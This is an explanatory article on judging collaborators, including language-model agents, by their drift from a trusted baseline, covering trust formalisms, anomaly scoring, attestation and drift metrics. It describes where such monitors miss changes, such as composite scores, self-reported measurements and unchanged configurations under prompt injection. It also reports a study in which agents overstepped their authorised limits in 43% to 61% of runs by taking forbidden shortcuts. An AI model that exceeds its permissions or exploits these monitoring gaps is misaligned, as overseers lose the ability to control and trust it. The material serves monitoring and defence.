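# Detecting untrustworthy collaborators by comparing their behaviour with a trusted baseline

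## What it means to judge a collaborator against its own trusted past

Baseline comparison checks whether a partner in a shared task still deserves trust. An evaluator (a person, a server or another software agent) records how a collaborator behaves during a period when there are independent grounds for trusting it. This record is the baseline. Later the evaluator measures the same behaviour again and calculates how far it has moved from the baseline. A large enough change is a reason to investigate, to take work away or to end the collaboration. The collaborator may be a phone that lends its processor to a neighbour, a mail program on a server, or an agent built on a language model, which is a program that uses the model's output to choose and carry out actions.

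The method addresses the problem that vetting usually happens before the work starts, while the work can then run for a long time. Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Rapid and Continuous Trust Evaluation for Effective Task Collaboration Through Siamese Model*, study devices that hand computing tasks to one another, and list several ways a well-chosen partner can go wrong partway through a task. Its network link can deteriorate, so that subtasks arrive late or get lost. It can take on other jobs that compete for the processor and memory, or start returning wrong results. None of this requires bad intent, and the requesting device's task fails either way.

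The evaluator mostly cannot observe a collaborator's intent and has to guess at it from actions, timings and results. In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis on trust between artificial agents, Marsh (1994) remarks that agents transparent enough to reveal how much they trusted each other would have little need for trust.

In an invented example, a software team uses an agent to review code changes. For a month, a senior engineer checks every review by hand and finds the work sound. Over that month, 60% of the agent's actions are file reads, 30% are test runs and 10% are writes, and the agent fails 5% of its tasks. These four numbers are the trusted record. Two months later, the engineer has stopped checking, and the mix is 45% reads, 30% test runs and 25% writes, with failures still at 5%. The team needs to decide whether the shift from reads to writes is a reason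 to worry.

### Trust as an expectation that someone acts on

For an evaluator, trust needs to be an expectation about what the collaborator will do, held firmly enough to act on. This is narrower than the everyday sense of trust, which also includes loyalty and affection. Zhu and Wang define trust as the likelihood that a device will complete the task, judged from its communication links, computing resources and results. In *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, which is about reputation computed from past outcomes, Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) treat one agent's trust in another as a prediction of good service. They add that the prediction needs constant maintenance because partners change their behaviour and evidence about them arrives bit by bit.

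Marsh's thesis is an early attempt to define trust in a way that a program can compute. He objected that designers of multi-agent systems (groups of programs that work together) assumed every agent was trustworthy, which might be acceptable in a laboratory but not outside one. He put trust on a scale from −1, complete distrust, to just below +1. He excluded +1 because it would mean blind trust, which he held is not trust, since the truster has stopped considering the other party. Informally, the number is the probability that one agent will behave as if it trusts another, so the definition ties trust to the truster's behaviour.

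He also tied it to a situation and a moment. A man may trust his brother to drive him to the airport, in Marsh's example, and not to fly the plane. The formula for trust in a particular situation is

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

where general trust is an estimate drawn from remembered dealings in similar situations. An optimistic agent takes the highest value in its memory, a pessimist the lowest, a realist the average. The agent cooperates only if situational trust exceeds a cooperation threshold:

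threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance

Suppose the team's general trust in the code reviewer is 0.7, with competence and utility both at 0.8. For a routine review, with importance 0.5 and risk 0.2, situational trust is 0.28 and the threshold is about 0.07, so the team lets the agent proceed. For merging code straight into a release, with importance and risk both at 0.9 and general trust unchanged, situational trust rises to 0.50 but the threshold rises to 0.54, so the team should refuse.

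Marsh himself listed flaws in the arithmetic. Multiplying negative utility by negative trust gives positive trust, and the threshold becomes infinite when competence and a negative trust value cancel out. Baseline comparison can still use the structure of the decision, in which the evaluator makes an estimate for a specific task and time and stops relying on the collaborator if that estimate falls below a threshold.

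Under this definition, a collaborator can become untrustworthy without doing anything blameworthy. To produce untrustworthy behaviour for their tests, Zhu and Wang pushed the collaborator's processor load above 85%, dropped data packets at random and altered task results. An overloaded server and a hijacked one both fail to behave as expected. The cause of the failure matters much more for what the evaluator should do next than for whether it should keep relying on the machine.

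### The loop

In Zhu and Wang's procedure, a server records the collaborator's resources and past results in a trusted state, then collects the same kinds of measurement in every half-second slot of the task. A Siamese network, which is a pair of identical neural networks with shared weights, turns both records into lists of numbers for comparison. If the similarity falls below the threshold, the server sends a stop instruction to the device that set the task. The loop has six steps in general form, applied here to the code reviewer.

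1. Record a reference. The team stores the four figures from the month in which the engineer checked everything.

2. Observe. The team collects the same figures from later work. It matters who supplies them. In Zhu and Wang's design the collaborator reports its own resource use to the server, which is reasonable for a device that may be overloaded and a weak arrangement for one that may be dishonest.

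3. Compute a drift score. Drift is any measured departure from the reference, whatever its cause, and the score says how large it is. The crudest useful score here is the share of actions that has moved from one kind to another. Reads have fallen by 15 percentage points and writes have risen by 15, so the score is 0.15.

4. Accumulate. One strange afternoon with six reviews in it proves little, while the same departure every day for a fortnight is harder to put down to chance. Zhu and Wang's loop leaves this step out: a single slot below the threshold ends the task.

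5. Compare with a threshold. If the team has set the limit at 0.10, a sustained score of 0.15 is over it.

6. Act. Zhu and Wang's system terminates the task. A software team has gentler options, such as withdrawing write access or having the engineer check reviews by hand again.

Zhu and Wang first define a collaborator as trusted if its current trust value, divided by its trust value at the time of recording, does not fall below the threshold. But an accurate trust value is hard to calculate in the middle of a task, so in the third step they use similarity to the reference instead. The two measures can give different results. Suppose the reviewer's failure rate dropped from 5% to 1% and nothing else changed. On any sensible measure of trust, the ratio would be above one and the agent would pass. Yet its similarity score may well fall, because a distance from the record doesn't distinguish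 improvement from decline unless the evaluator builds that distinction in.

### Where the comparison comes from

The decision at the end of the loop comes from Marsh's work, and the comparison before it has its roots in computer security. In the intrusion-detection model that Dorothy Denning published in 1987, a monitoring system keeps a historical profile of each user, compares new audit records (log entries of what users do) with the relevant profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. This approach relies on intruders behaving in ways that are unusual for the account, so no one has to know in advance what an attack looks like.

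Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs instead of people. They borrowed the immune system's distinction between self and other, and defined "self" as a program's normal pattern of system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, read it, reserve memory and so on. Their method records which calls follow each call one place later, two places later and so on within a short window. It then scores a later run by counting the pairings missing from that record, as a percentage of the most that could be missing. In their worked example, a sequence of eight calls has 18 possible mismatches when calls are compared up to three places apart. Changing one call produces four mismatches, a score of 22%.

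On a real program, the record was surprisingly steady. The group traced sendmail, a mail program that ran with full privileges on the machine, over 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of. After about 3,000 system calls, almost no new patterns appeared. Other common programs, compared with sendmail's record using a window of eleven calls, had mismatch scores between 4.7% and 38%. Successful attacks on sendmail and on a printing program, each compared with its own program's record, scored between 0.3% and 5.3%. Those scores are small, but sendmail's own normal messages scored zero, partly because the group had added every mismatch from normal mail to the record as it went along.

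### Its own past, its peers or its task

An evaluator can compare a collaborator with its own past, its peers, or the task it has permission to do. Each comparison leads to a different interpretation of the code reviewer's jump from 10% writes to 25%.

A sudden jump in a reviewer's behaviour is immediately noticeable when compared with that reviewer's own past. The comparison doesn't require a theory of how reviewers should behave, only a period when someone had good reason to trust this reviewer.

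Now suppose the team runs four other review agents on the same code. If all four have also risen to about 25%, the work has probably changed; perhaps the team asked its agents to apply small fixes themselves. If the other four are still at 10%, the first agent is worth investigating. Peer comparison doesn't require a trusted period, so it is useful when no one kept records. But it can't detect a problem that affects the whole group at once, as might happen when the agents share an underlying model. It also assumes that the peers are alike. Forrest and colleagues built their records for a particular machine, software version, configuration and pattern of use, and conjectured that most systems would each have a distinct record. A record borrowed from another machine could therefore raise alarms about harmless differences in how the two are set up or used.

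A third kind of reference is the task itself. If the team authorised the agent to write comments only in review files, a single write to a file of passwords is a violation, whatever the percentages are. A rise from 10% to 25% is not a violation if every write goes where it should. Fink, Levitt and Ko formally specified which operations a privileged program may perform. Forrest and colleagues contrast this with their own approach of recording normal runs, which they argue is attractive because no one has to derive a specification from the program's code. The drawback is that a recording contains only what happened while it was being made, so it leaves out rare legitimate actions and includes bad habits that no one authorised.

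The task, the collaborator's peers and its own past work well together as references. Violating the task is serious whether or not the collaborator's behaviour has drifted, and comparison with peers helps explain drift once it appears. But when every action is still within the collaborator's permissions and it has no comparable peers, only comparison with its own past can show that it has changed.

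### Two assumptions and two errors

Comparing a collaborator with its own trusted past assumes that it was trustworthy when the evaluator recorded the baseline, and that its measured behaviour will change if it stops being trustworthy.

Suppose the first assumption is false, and the code-review agent was already approving a certain kind of security flaw during the supervised month without the engineer noticing. That fault is now part of the reference. As long as the agent keeps making the same mistake, it matches its record perfectly, and if someone fixes the fault, the fix registers as drift. More monitoring does not help, because every later score is a distance from the same flawed reference.

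The second assumption is only that untrustworthiness produces change. An alarm is informative only to the extent that the converse is also roughly true, that change comes only from untrustworthiness. Forrest and colleagues state both requirements for their own case: a program's system calls must be consistent during normal operation, and an attack must produce unusual ones. Either requirement can fail while the other holds, so there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the collaborator is trustworthy and whether the evaluator measures a change.

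| | Little drift | Marked drift |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| Untrustworthy | Missed case | Correct detection |

The code reviewer falls in the false-alarm cell if the share of test runs doubles because the team adopts a new testing tool, one of many harmless reasons for drift. If it starts approving everything from one contributor without reading it properly, but still opens the same number of files, runs the same tests and fails 5% of its tasks, it falls in the missed-case cell. None of the four recorded figures changes, so no score computed from them can change.

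Missed cases also appear in the early work. Forrest and colleagues did not expect to catch an intruder who logs in with someone else's password, or one who takes a file just before a program restricts access to it, because the program keeps making its normal calls. Zhu and Wang tested their system on 30 time slots, ten of them anomalous, with a similarity threshold of 0.85. It found nine of the anomalies and missed one whose score was very close to the threshold.

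Adjusting the threshold trades false alarms for missed detections, and sometimes no setting avoids both. Forrest and colleagues traced a forwarding loop, in which two mail accounts forward to each other and messages bounce between them. The loop can slow a machine down but isn't malicious. It scored 2.3%, while an actual intrusion, which used an old mail alias to let an outsider modify files on the machine, scored 0.3%. Any threshold low enough to catch the intruder would also flag the loop. That would be a false alarm for an evaluator looking for intruders, but useful to one who only wants the mail delivered, because the loop is a real fault.

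## Recording the trusted state

A drift score can only measure changes in signals the evaluator recorded, which is why the code reviewer's careless approvals never showed in its four figures. The evaluator has to choose these signals before knowing what will go wrong, and collect them while someone still has independent reasons to trust the collaborator.

### What an evaluator can record

Task outcomes come closest to what the evaluator cares about, but they are slow and expensive to collect because someone has to know the right answer. Zhu and Wang reduce them to one digit per half-second slot, 1 if every result is correct and 0 if any is wrong, so a slot with one wrong result is recorded the same way as a slot with fifty.

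Computing and network measurements can reveal a problem before any result is wrong. Zhu and Wang record the average packet delay, the number of subtasks that arrive, the processor load and the average time to finish a subtask. An overloaded machine or a failing link affects these measurements, but a hijacked server with spare capacity can have normal values for all four.

For agents built on language models, tool calls (requests to search the web, open a file or change a database) serve roughly the same purpose as system calls did for Forrest and colleagues. The evaluator can record which tools an agent calls, how often, in what order and with what inputs, and should also keep what the tools return. *TraceAegis* (2025), which presents a detector for abnormal agent behaviour, traces anomalies mainly to the user's instructions and the tools' responses. If the code reviewer starts writing to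 unfamiliar files straight after opening a document containing instructions to do so, the evaluator can find the cause in the stored document.

Anyone who receives the answers can read their text, which can reveal changes in tone, length or judgement that don't affect the tool calls. The text also varies a great deal when nothing is wrong. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the share of distinct answers reached 100% at a temperature of 0.7 and could be as low as 9% at a temperature of zero. (Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.) A reference for text therefore needs several answers to the same prompt, so that the evaluator knows how much ordinary answers differ.

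Probes are fixed questions asked only for comparison. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the work can't explain a change in the answers. Probes require extra requests, and a collaborator that recognises them can take special care over its replies.

The last signal is the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes MindGuard, a system that examines attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. MindGuard detected poisoned tools with an average precision of 94–99%, but it needs access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial model don't have. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol called SVIP that partly avoids this problem by converting a model's hidden states into a signal that outsiders can use to identify the model.

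| Signal | Who can collect it first-hand | When the evaluator depends on the collaborator's side |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcomes | Whoever checks the results | The collaborator grades its own work |
| Computing and network measurements | The sender can time replies; only the host machine can read its processor load | Someone else runs the host |
| Tool calls | Whoever runs the tools or the gateway to them | The collaborator runs its own tools |
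| Text of answers | The recipient | Only for reasoning or drafts that the recipient never sees |
| Answers to probes | Whoever asks | Never |
| Activations | Whoever runs the model | Someone else runs the model |

The right-hand column matters most when the collaborators belong to different organisations. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for agents that pass tasks to one another, lets agents collaborate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. An evaluator working with another organisation's agent may therefore have only the messages, the results and the timings it measures itself, and must rely on the other organisation's reports for everything else.

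### The Agent Stability Index

An evaluator can also combine many signals into one number. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index for teams of language-model agents, built from twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
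| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agent calls; in what order; with what inputs |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed per hand-over; whether each agent keeps to its role |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in answer length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

Rath rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable, averages the three measures in each group, and takes a weighted sum of the group averages. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. Rath then computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and declares drift when it falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

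The list of measures is a useful checklist, but the single score can hide serious changes. Suppose all three tool-use measures fall to 0 while the other nine stay at 1. The index is then 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75. Because the alarm is raised only when the index is below 0.75, it would miss a complete change in how an agent uses its tools. The rate of human intervention, which Rath calls "the ultimate drift indicator", has a weight of only a third of 0.20, so it can lower the index by less than 0.07. An evaluator that uses a composite score should also keep the separate measures and set limits on the most important ones.

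Rath also doesn't say how to convert the raw statistics to the 0–1 scale. Several of them have no natural upper limit, so two teams could compute different indices from the same logs. The first 20 interactions are a trusted state only if someone has checked them, since early behaviour isn't necessarily sound.

The paper's figures on how common drift is and how well remedies work come from simulation. In Rath's 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems, and three remedies together cut drift by 81.5%. The methods section makes clear that both the workflows and the months of observation were simulated, though the limitations section reads like that of a field study, because it refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months. The figures follow from assumptions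 about how agents drift, so they can't confirm those assumptions.

### How much data a reference needs

Twenty interactions are also too few to establish much about reliability. If a collaborator's true failure rate is p and its tasks are independent, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

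p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, p, is 13.9%. A collaborator that fails one task in seven would produce that record by luck about once in twenty attempts. The limit falls to 3.0% after 100 observations without a failure and to 0.37% after 800, the number of requests used for one published fingerprint of a language model.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut that gives nearly the same answers. Surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication can divide 3 by their number of patients, provided there are more than 30, to get an upper limit on its rate. By that rule, an evaluator needs about 300 tasks without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

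A record with some failures is just as uncertain. The code reviewer failed 5% of its tasks in the supervised month. If that was 1 failure in 20 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 22%, but if it was 40 in 800, the upper limit is about 6.5%. A later rise to 10% would be unremarkable in the first case and a strong sign of change in the second, so a baseline should store counts as well as percentages.

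Small records also leave out legitimate behaviour. If an agent legitimately uses a tool in 1% of its actions, there is an 82% chance that a record of 20 actions won't include it. The chance falls to 37% for 100 actions and about 0.03% for 800. With the smaller records, the first honest use of the tool after recording may well look like new behaviour.

Tool calls accumulate much faster than checked outcomes, since a single task may involve a hundred calls. But calls within the same task are not independent observations. For example, an agent that starts with a mistaken plan will make a series of related calls. The number of separate tasks is therefore a safer guide to how much the evaluator knows.

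### Recording the circumstances

The same collaborator behaves differently in different circumstances, so a reference should record the circumstances of each action. Suppose writes make up 5% of the code reviewer's actions when it reviews bug fixes and 30% when it reviews updates to outside libraries, which need small corrections. During the supervised month, 80% of its actions are on bug fixes and 20% on library updates, so its overall share of writes is 10%. Two months later, 20% are on bug fixes and 80% on library updates. The overall share is now 25%, the same rise that worried the team, although the agent treats each kind of review as it did before. The team can see this immediately if it stored the type of task with every action.

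Load matters in the same way. Zhu and Wang disabled all third-party applications while they recorded normal behaviour, so their baseline describes a lightly loaded machine. They also used a clustering algorithm to keep the 4,000 most similar records as examples of normal operation. This helps a network learn normal behaviour, but it removes some of the ordinary variation the system would meet in use, where a routine backup might resemble an anomaly.

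For a language-model agent, the evaluator also needs to record the length of the conversation. The model rereads earlier messages and tool results at each step, and Rath suggests that irrelevant material builds up there and degrades decisions. The first 20 interactions of a workflow have a short history, so an evaluator that compares them with interactions 400 to 450 can't tell whether the agent has changed over time or simply behaves this way in long conversations. It is better to compare interactions from similar points in the workflow. Model settings such as temperature should be recorded for the same reason.

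Recording this much detail leaves fewer observations for each combination of circumstances. Four types of task and two levels of load make eight combinations, so 800 clean observations spread evenly over them leave 100 in each. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.37% for the whole record but 3.0% for any single combination. An evaluator with little data should separate only the circumstances it expects to make a large difference.

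### Remote attestation

A collaborator's software can serve as a reference too. In remote attestation, a machine sends signed evidence of what it is running, and a checker compares that evidence with approved values. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general scheme, called RATS, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It calls the machine the Attester and the checker the Verifier. A Relying Party uses the Verifier's result to decide what to allow. The approved values are called "reference values", though other documents call them "known-good values" or "golden measurements".

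Applied to the code reviewer, the procedure might run as follows.

1. During the supervised month, the team computes a hash of the agent's program, its model file and its standing instructions. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes.

2. Later, the Verifier sends the agent's machine a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.

3. A protected part of the machine computes the hashes again and signs them together with the nonce, which shows that the signature is new and not a copy of an old one.

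4. The Verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the reference values.

5. If they match, the team's server accepts the agent's work.

The third step deals with much of the self-reporting problem. Birkholz and colleagues require the measuring component to be isolated from the one it measures, so that compromised software can't report on itself. In their example, code in the machine's read-only memory measures the program that starts the computer, which then measures the core of the operating system before launching it. The Verifier still has to trust the bottom layer, usually because the manufacturer vouches for it.

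A single mismatched hash is enough for attestation to prove that something is different, so it doesn't need hundreds of observations. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the remote system was launched with the approved software, but that software may still behave badly. A harmless update also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove bad behaviour.

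In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) added a check of each agent's model, tools and standing instructions to existing identity checks in a simulated network of organisations. They ran each attack 75 times or slightly fewer, across five models. When an attacker secretly swapped the model, identity checks stopped none of the attempts and the configuration check stopped them all. The substitute did its job normally, so its behaviour did not reveal the swap. Against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, the defence succeeded 52% of the time with or without the configuration check, because the attack changes the agent's behaviour but not its configuration.

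In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the report comes from the machine hosting the agent, so a compromised host can send a false one. Special hardware can make such reports much harder to forge, but *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes using this hardware as typically infeasible for agents that use a model through a large commercial service, because the service would have to change how it runs its models.

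Attesting to a safety filter has the same gap. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves a particular filter ran on each answer. The system detected every simulated attempt at tampering, but one of the filters they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content. They warn developers not to advertise such a proof as a guarantee of safety.

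### Declared limits

A collaborator's stated purpose and permissions can be recorded before it does any work. In the A2A protocol, they appear in an agent card, a document that lists an agent's skills. The agent or its provider writes the card, so it is another self-report. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires software to treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server.

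An evaluator can test whether an agent's behaviour matches its declaration. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a program that reads an agent's card and generates three kinds of probe. For a weather agent, the first is a request within its declared skill, such as today's weather in Paris. The second is an unrelated request that it should refuse, such as scheduling a meeting. The third is close to the declared skill but outside it, such as how much snow Boston had last winter. A language model grades the replies, and the program also checks the tool calls where they are visible. This can catch an agent that calls a tool it never declared and then politely refuses the request, which the reply alone would not reveal. AgentTrust then sets the agent's whole trust score to zero. Red Hat gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and notes that the method is harder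 to apply to agents with dozens of rarely used tools.

Declared limits can reveal misconduct that was there from the start. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define an agent's authority by the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue. They call any overstep "authorization drift", even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. They gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that broke the limits. The models best at completing the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, with no attacker involved. Yet for 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one run across eight models succeeded without a violation.

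Cao and colleagues planted the shortcuts, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. But every model's rate was stable across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of less than two percentage points. Overstepping at such a steady rate would already be part of the reference, so it would not show up as drift.

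## Scoring similarity between present and trusted behaviour

To compare a trusted record with a newer record of the same signals, an evaluator needs a rule that turns the pair into a number. The choice of rule can decide the outcome, because the same change in the code reviewer's use of tools can look negligible by one common measure and very large by another. Every measure also cannot detect some kinds of change.

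### Zhu and Wang's learned comparison

Zhu and Wang let a neural network learn the rule from examples. The measurements affect one another, so Zhu and Wang wanted to compare them as a whole. They represent each half-second slot as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The first point holds the two communication measurements (packet delay and subtasks received), the second holds the two computing measurements (processor load and time per subtask), and the third holds the task result, 1 or 0. The arrows show which measurements affect which, running from communication to computing and from both to the result.

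The server builds one graph from the trusted record and another from the current slot. The Siamese network turns each graph into an embedding, here a list of 64 numbers. Each point k starts with a random list of numbers, u_k, which the network updates twice:

new u_k = tanh(W₁R_k + σ(sum of u over the neighbouring points))

R_k stands for the measurements at that point and W₁ for a table of learned weights. The function σ is a small neural network with two layers, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The first update gives each point its own measurements. The second also brings in its neighbours' measurements, so a slow link can influence the numbers stored for the processor. The network then adds up the three points and applies a second table of weights:

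U = W₂(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)

The trust value is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

similarity = (U_trusted · U_now) ÷ (‖U_trusted‖ × ‖U_now‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, so the fraction equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The task ends if the value falls below 0.85, a limit that Zhu and Wang do not explain.

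Training sets the weights so as to minimise

sum over all training pairs of (similarity − y)²

where y is 1 for two normal slots and −1 for a normal slot paired with an anomalous one. A normal pair that scores 0.9 adds only 0.01 to this sum, while an anomalous pair with the same score adds 3.61. The method therefore needs examples of untrustworthy behaviour as well as a trusted record. The network learns to separate the kinds of anomaly in its training data, and nothing guarantees that a different kind will move the embedding.

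### The test with two servers and a phone

For the test, a Google Pixel 8 phone sent tasks over Bluetooth to a Dell server, while a second Dell server did the scoring. Each task consisted of 200 small Python programs. Zhu and Wang ran 2,000 tasks to collect data and produced 1,000 anomalous records by loading the processor, dropping packets and altering results. Their system detected nine out of ten anomalies in a final comparison over 30 slots, or 15 seconds of work. Bipartite graph matching, an older method that pairs up the points of two graphs, detected four out of ten.

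Ten anomalies are too few to estimate the detection rates precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to almost 100% for the new system, which caught nine of the ten, and 12% to 74% for graph matching, which caught four. Both methods scored the same slots, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But even if the new system caught everything that graph matching caught, the two would differ on only five slots, and if they were equally good, one of them would catch all five about one time in sixteen.

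The text also gives no false-alarm rate for the 20 normal slots. Even if none of them raised a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 13.9%, by the same calculation as for 20 tasks without a failure. A rate that high would stop an honest collaborator after about four seconds on average, because there are two slots a second and a single low score ends the task.

It is also unclear how much the graph and the network contribute. Every slot has the same three points and arrows, so only the five measurements differ. A simple distance between two lists of five numbers might have worked as well, but Zhu and Wang didn't test one.

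Even if the network is good, it depends on measurements that the collaborator reports about itself. Zhu and Wang assume that these reports arrive reliably, but they could still be false.

Two later designs from the same group move some of the recording elsewhere. In *Trust Semantics Distillation for Collaborator Selection via Memory-Augmented Agentic AI* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server monitors each collaboration and records the collaborator's throughput, packet loss, speed and accuracy. A language model then summarises the history in phrases such as "throughput shows a decreasing trend". The devices still report their own idle resources. In *Semantic Chain-of-Trust* (Zhu, Wang and Niyato, 2025), the device that set the task keeps the performance records, and its agents review them only when its processor is idle. They check collaborators with a declining trend more often than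 stable ones. This saves resources, but a review of past tasks cannot stop a task halfway through, as the slot-by-slot system was designed to do.

### Cosine similarity on a mix of tools

An evaluator can also apply cosine similarity directly to raw figures, without a network. The code reviewer's trusted mix of reads, test runs and writes was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose a later batch comes out at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a milder version of the shift that worried the team. The share of writes has doubled, yet the calculation gives

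(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.678 × 0.616) = 0.98

Even the original shift, to 45% reads and 25% writes, scores 0.95. An agent that picked among the three tools at random would score 0.851 and just pass a threshold of 0.85.

These scores are high for two reasons. First, shares are never negative, so two lists of shares can't point in opposite directions, and most pairs in which every action has some share are separated by a fairly small angle. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same effect more generally, finding that cosine similarity is biased upward when data are not centred on zero. Second, large entries dominate the sum. Reads contribute 0.30 to the numerator above and writes only 0.02, so a change in a rare action has little effect on the score, even though rare actions are often the ones that can do damage.

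Zhu and Wang's threshold of 0.85 doesn't carry over to raw shares or to other kinds of embedding. Their training pushes anomalous slots towards −1, so 0.85 is strict on their scale but very loose here.

Cosine similarity also ignores total volume. *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives an example of two invented vectors whose similarity stays at 0.8 when one is multiplied by five. This is useful when only the pattern matters, but a drawback when size matters too. If the code reviewer goes from 20 writes a day to 100, and its reads and test runs also rise fivefold, its similarity to the trusted record is exactly 1. An evaluator that needs to detect changes in volume has to track it separately.

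### Chi-squared tests and lists of known tools

A chi-squared test works with counts. For each kind of action, the evaluator takes the difference between the observed and expected counts, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. Over 200 calls, the trusted mix predicts 120 reads, 60 test runs and 20 writes, and the new mix gives 100, 60 and 40:

(100 − 120)² ÷ 120 + (60 − 60)² ÷ 60 + (40 − 20)² ÷ 20 = 3.3 + 0 + 20 = 23.3

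An agent with unchanged habits would produce a value this large roughly once in 100,000 batches (p ≈ 0.00001). Reads and writes both changed by 20 calls, but writes contribute six times as much to the value because only 20 were expected. The shift is almost impossible to attribute to chance, even though the cosine similarity is 0.98.

Rath uses this statistic for tool choice in the Agent Stability Index. It needs some care, for three reasons.

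The calculation treats the trusted shares as exact. If they came from a sample of 200 calls, the test should compare two samples, which gives a statistic of 8.5 and a p-value of 0.014. This is still evidence of change, but it is far weaker than the first result.

The test also assumes that all calls are independent, but calls within a task are not. If the 200 calls contain only as much information as 40 independent ones, the test statistic falls from 23.3 to 4.7 and the p-value rises to 0.10.

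Finally, the statistic grows with the amount of data. A shift of one percentage point from reads to writes, measured over 20,000 calls, also gives 23.3. A small p-value is evidence that something changed, but the evaluator has to look at the shares to judge whether the change is large enough to matter.

Now suppose the code reviewer starts using a file-deletion tool it has never used before in 2% of its calls, while the other tools keep their relative proportions. Cosine similarity is 0.9995. The chi-squared formula fails because it would divide by an expected count of zero. The two-sample version works, but with 200 calls in each period it gives a statistic of about 4.0 and a p-value of 0.26, so an evaluator relying on it would ignore four deletions.

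Checking each call against a list of the tools used in the trusted period flags the new tool the first time the agent uses it. If 2% of the agent's calls use the new tool, there is a 98% chance of flagging it within 200 calls. Forrest and colleagues applied the same principle to system calls. Their record for sendmail lists about 1,500 pairings but not how often each normally occurs, and it also omits timing and the inputs to each call.

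The list has the opposite weakness to cosine similarity. An agent's share of write actions can rise from 10% to 90% without triggering it, because writing was always on the list. Both checks are easy to run, so an evaluator can use the list alongside a test of frequencies.

### Divergence between distributions

Divergences measure how far one set of shares is from another. Rath proposes using one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to compare the inputs an agent gives its tools. It multiplies each present share p by log(p/q), where q is the corresponding share in the reference, and adds up the results. If the agent now does something that never occurred in the reference, q is zero and the divergence is infinite.

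The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each period with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q) ÷ 2

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0, for identical shares, to 1, for periods that have no action in common. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) chose its square root as the default measure because it reacts strongly when a category appears in one period and not in the other. The code reviewer's figures show the same sensitivity. The shift from reads to writes has a divergence of 0.016 and the new deletion tool has one of 0.010, so the new tool counts for about two thirds as much as the shift, compared with about a fortieth when both are measured as a loss of cosine similarity.

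| Change from the trusted mix | Cosine similarity | Chi-squared, 200 calls | Jensen–Shannon divergence | List of known tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes double to 20%, reads fall to 50% | 0.98 | 23.3 | 0.016 | No alarm |
| Agent picks among the three tools at random | 0.85 | 133 | 0.076 | No alarm |
| New tool in 2% of calls | 0.9995 | Undefined | 0.010 | Alarm |
| Same mix, but writes come before tests | 1 | 0 | 0 | No alarm |

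The divergence has no obvious unit, so the evaluator needs to know what an unchanged agent would score. For three tools, an exact reference and 200 calls, chance alone produces a divergence of about 0.002 on average. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection* instead shuffles the observed shares among the categories many times and expresses the real distance relative to the shuffled ones. This shows how much closer the two periods are than a random assignment would be, but not whether the remaining gap is larger than sampling noise, which the evaluator needs to know to detect a changed collaborator.

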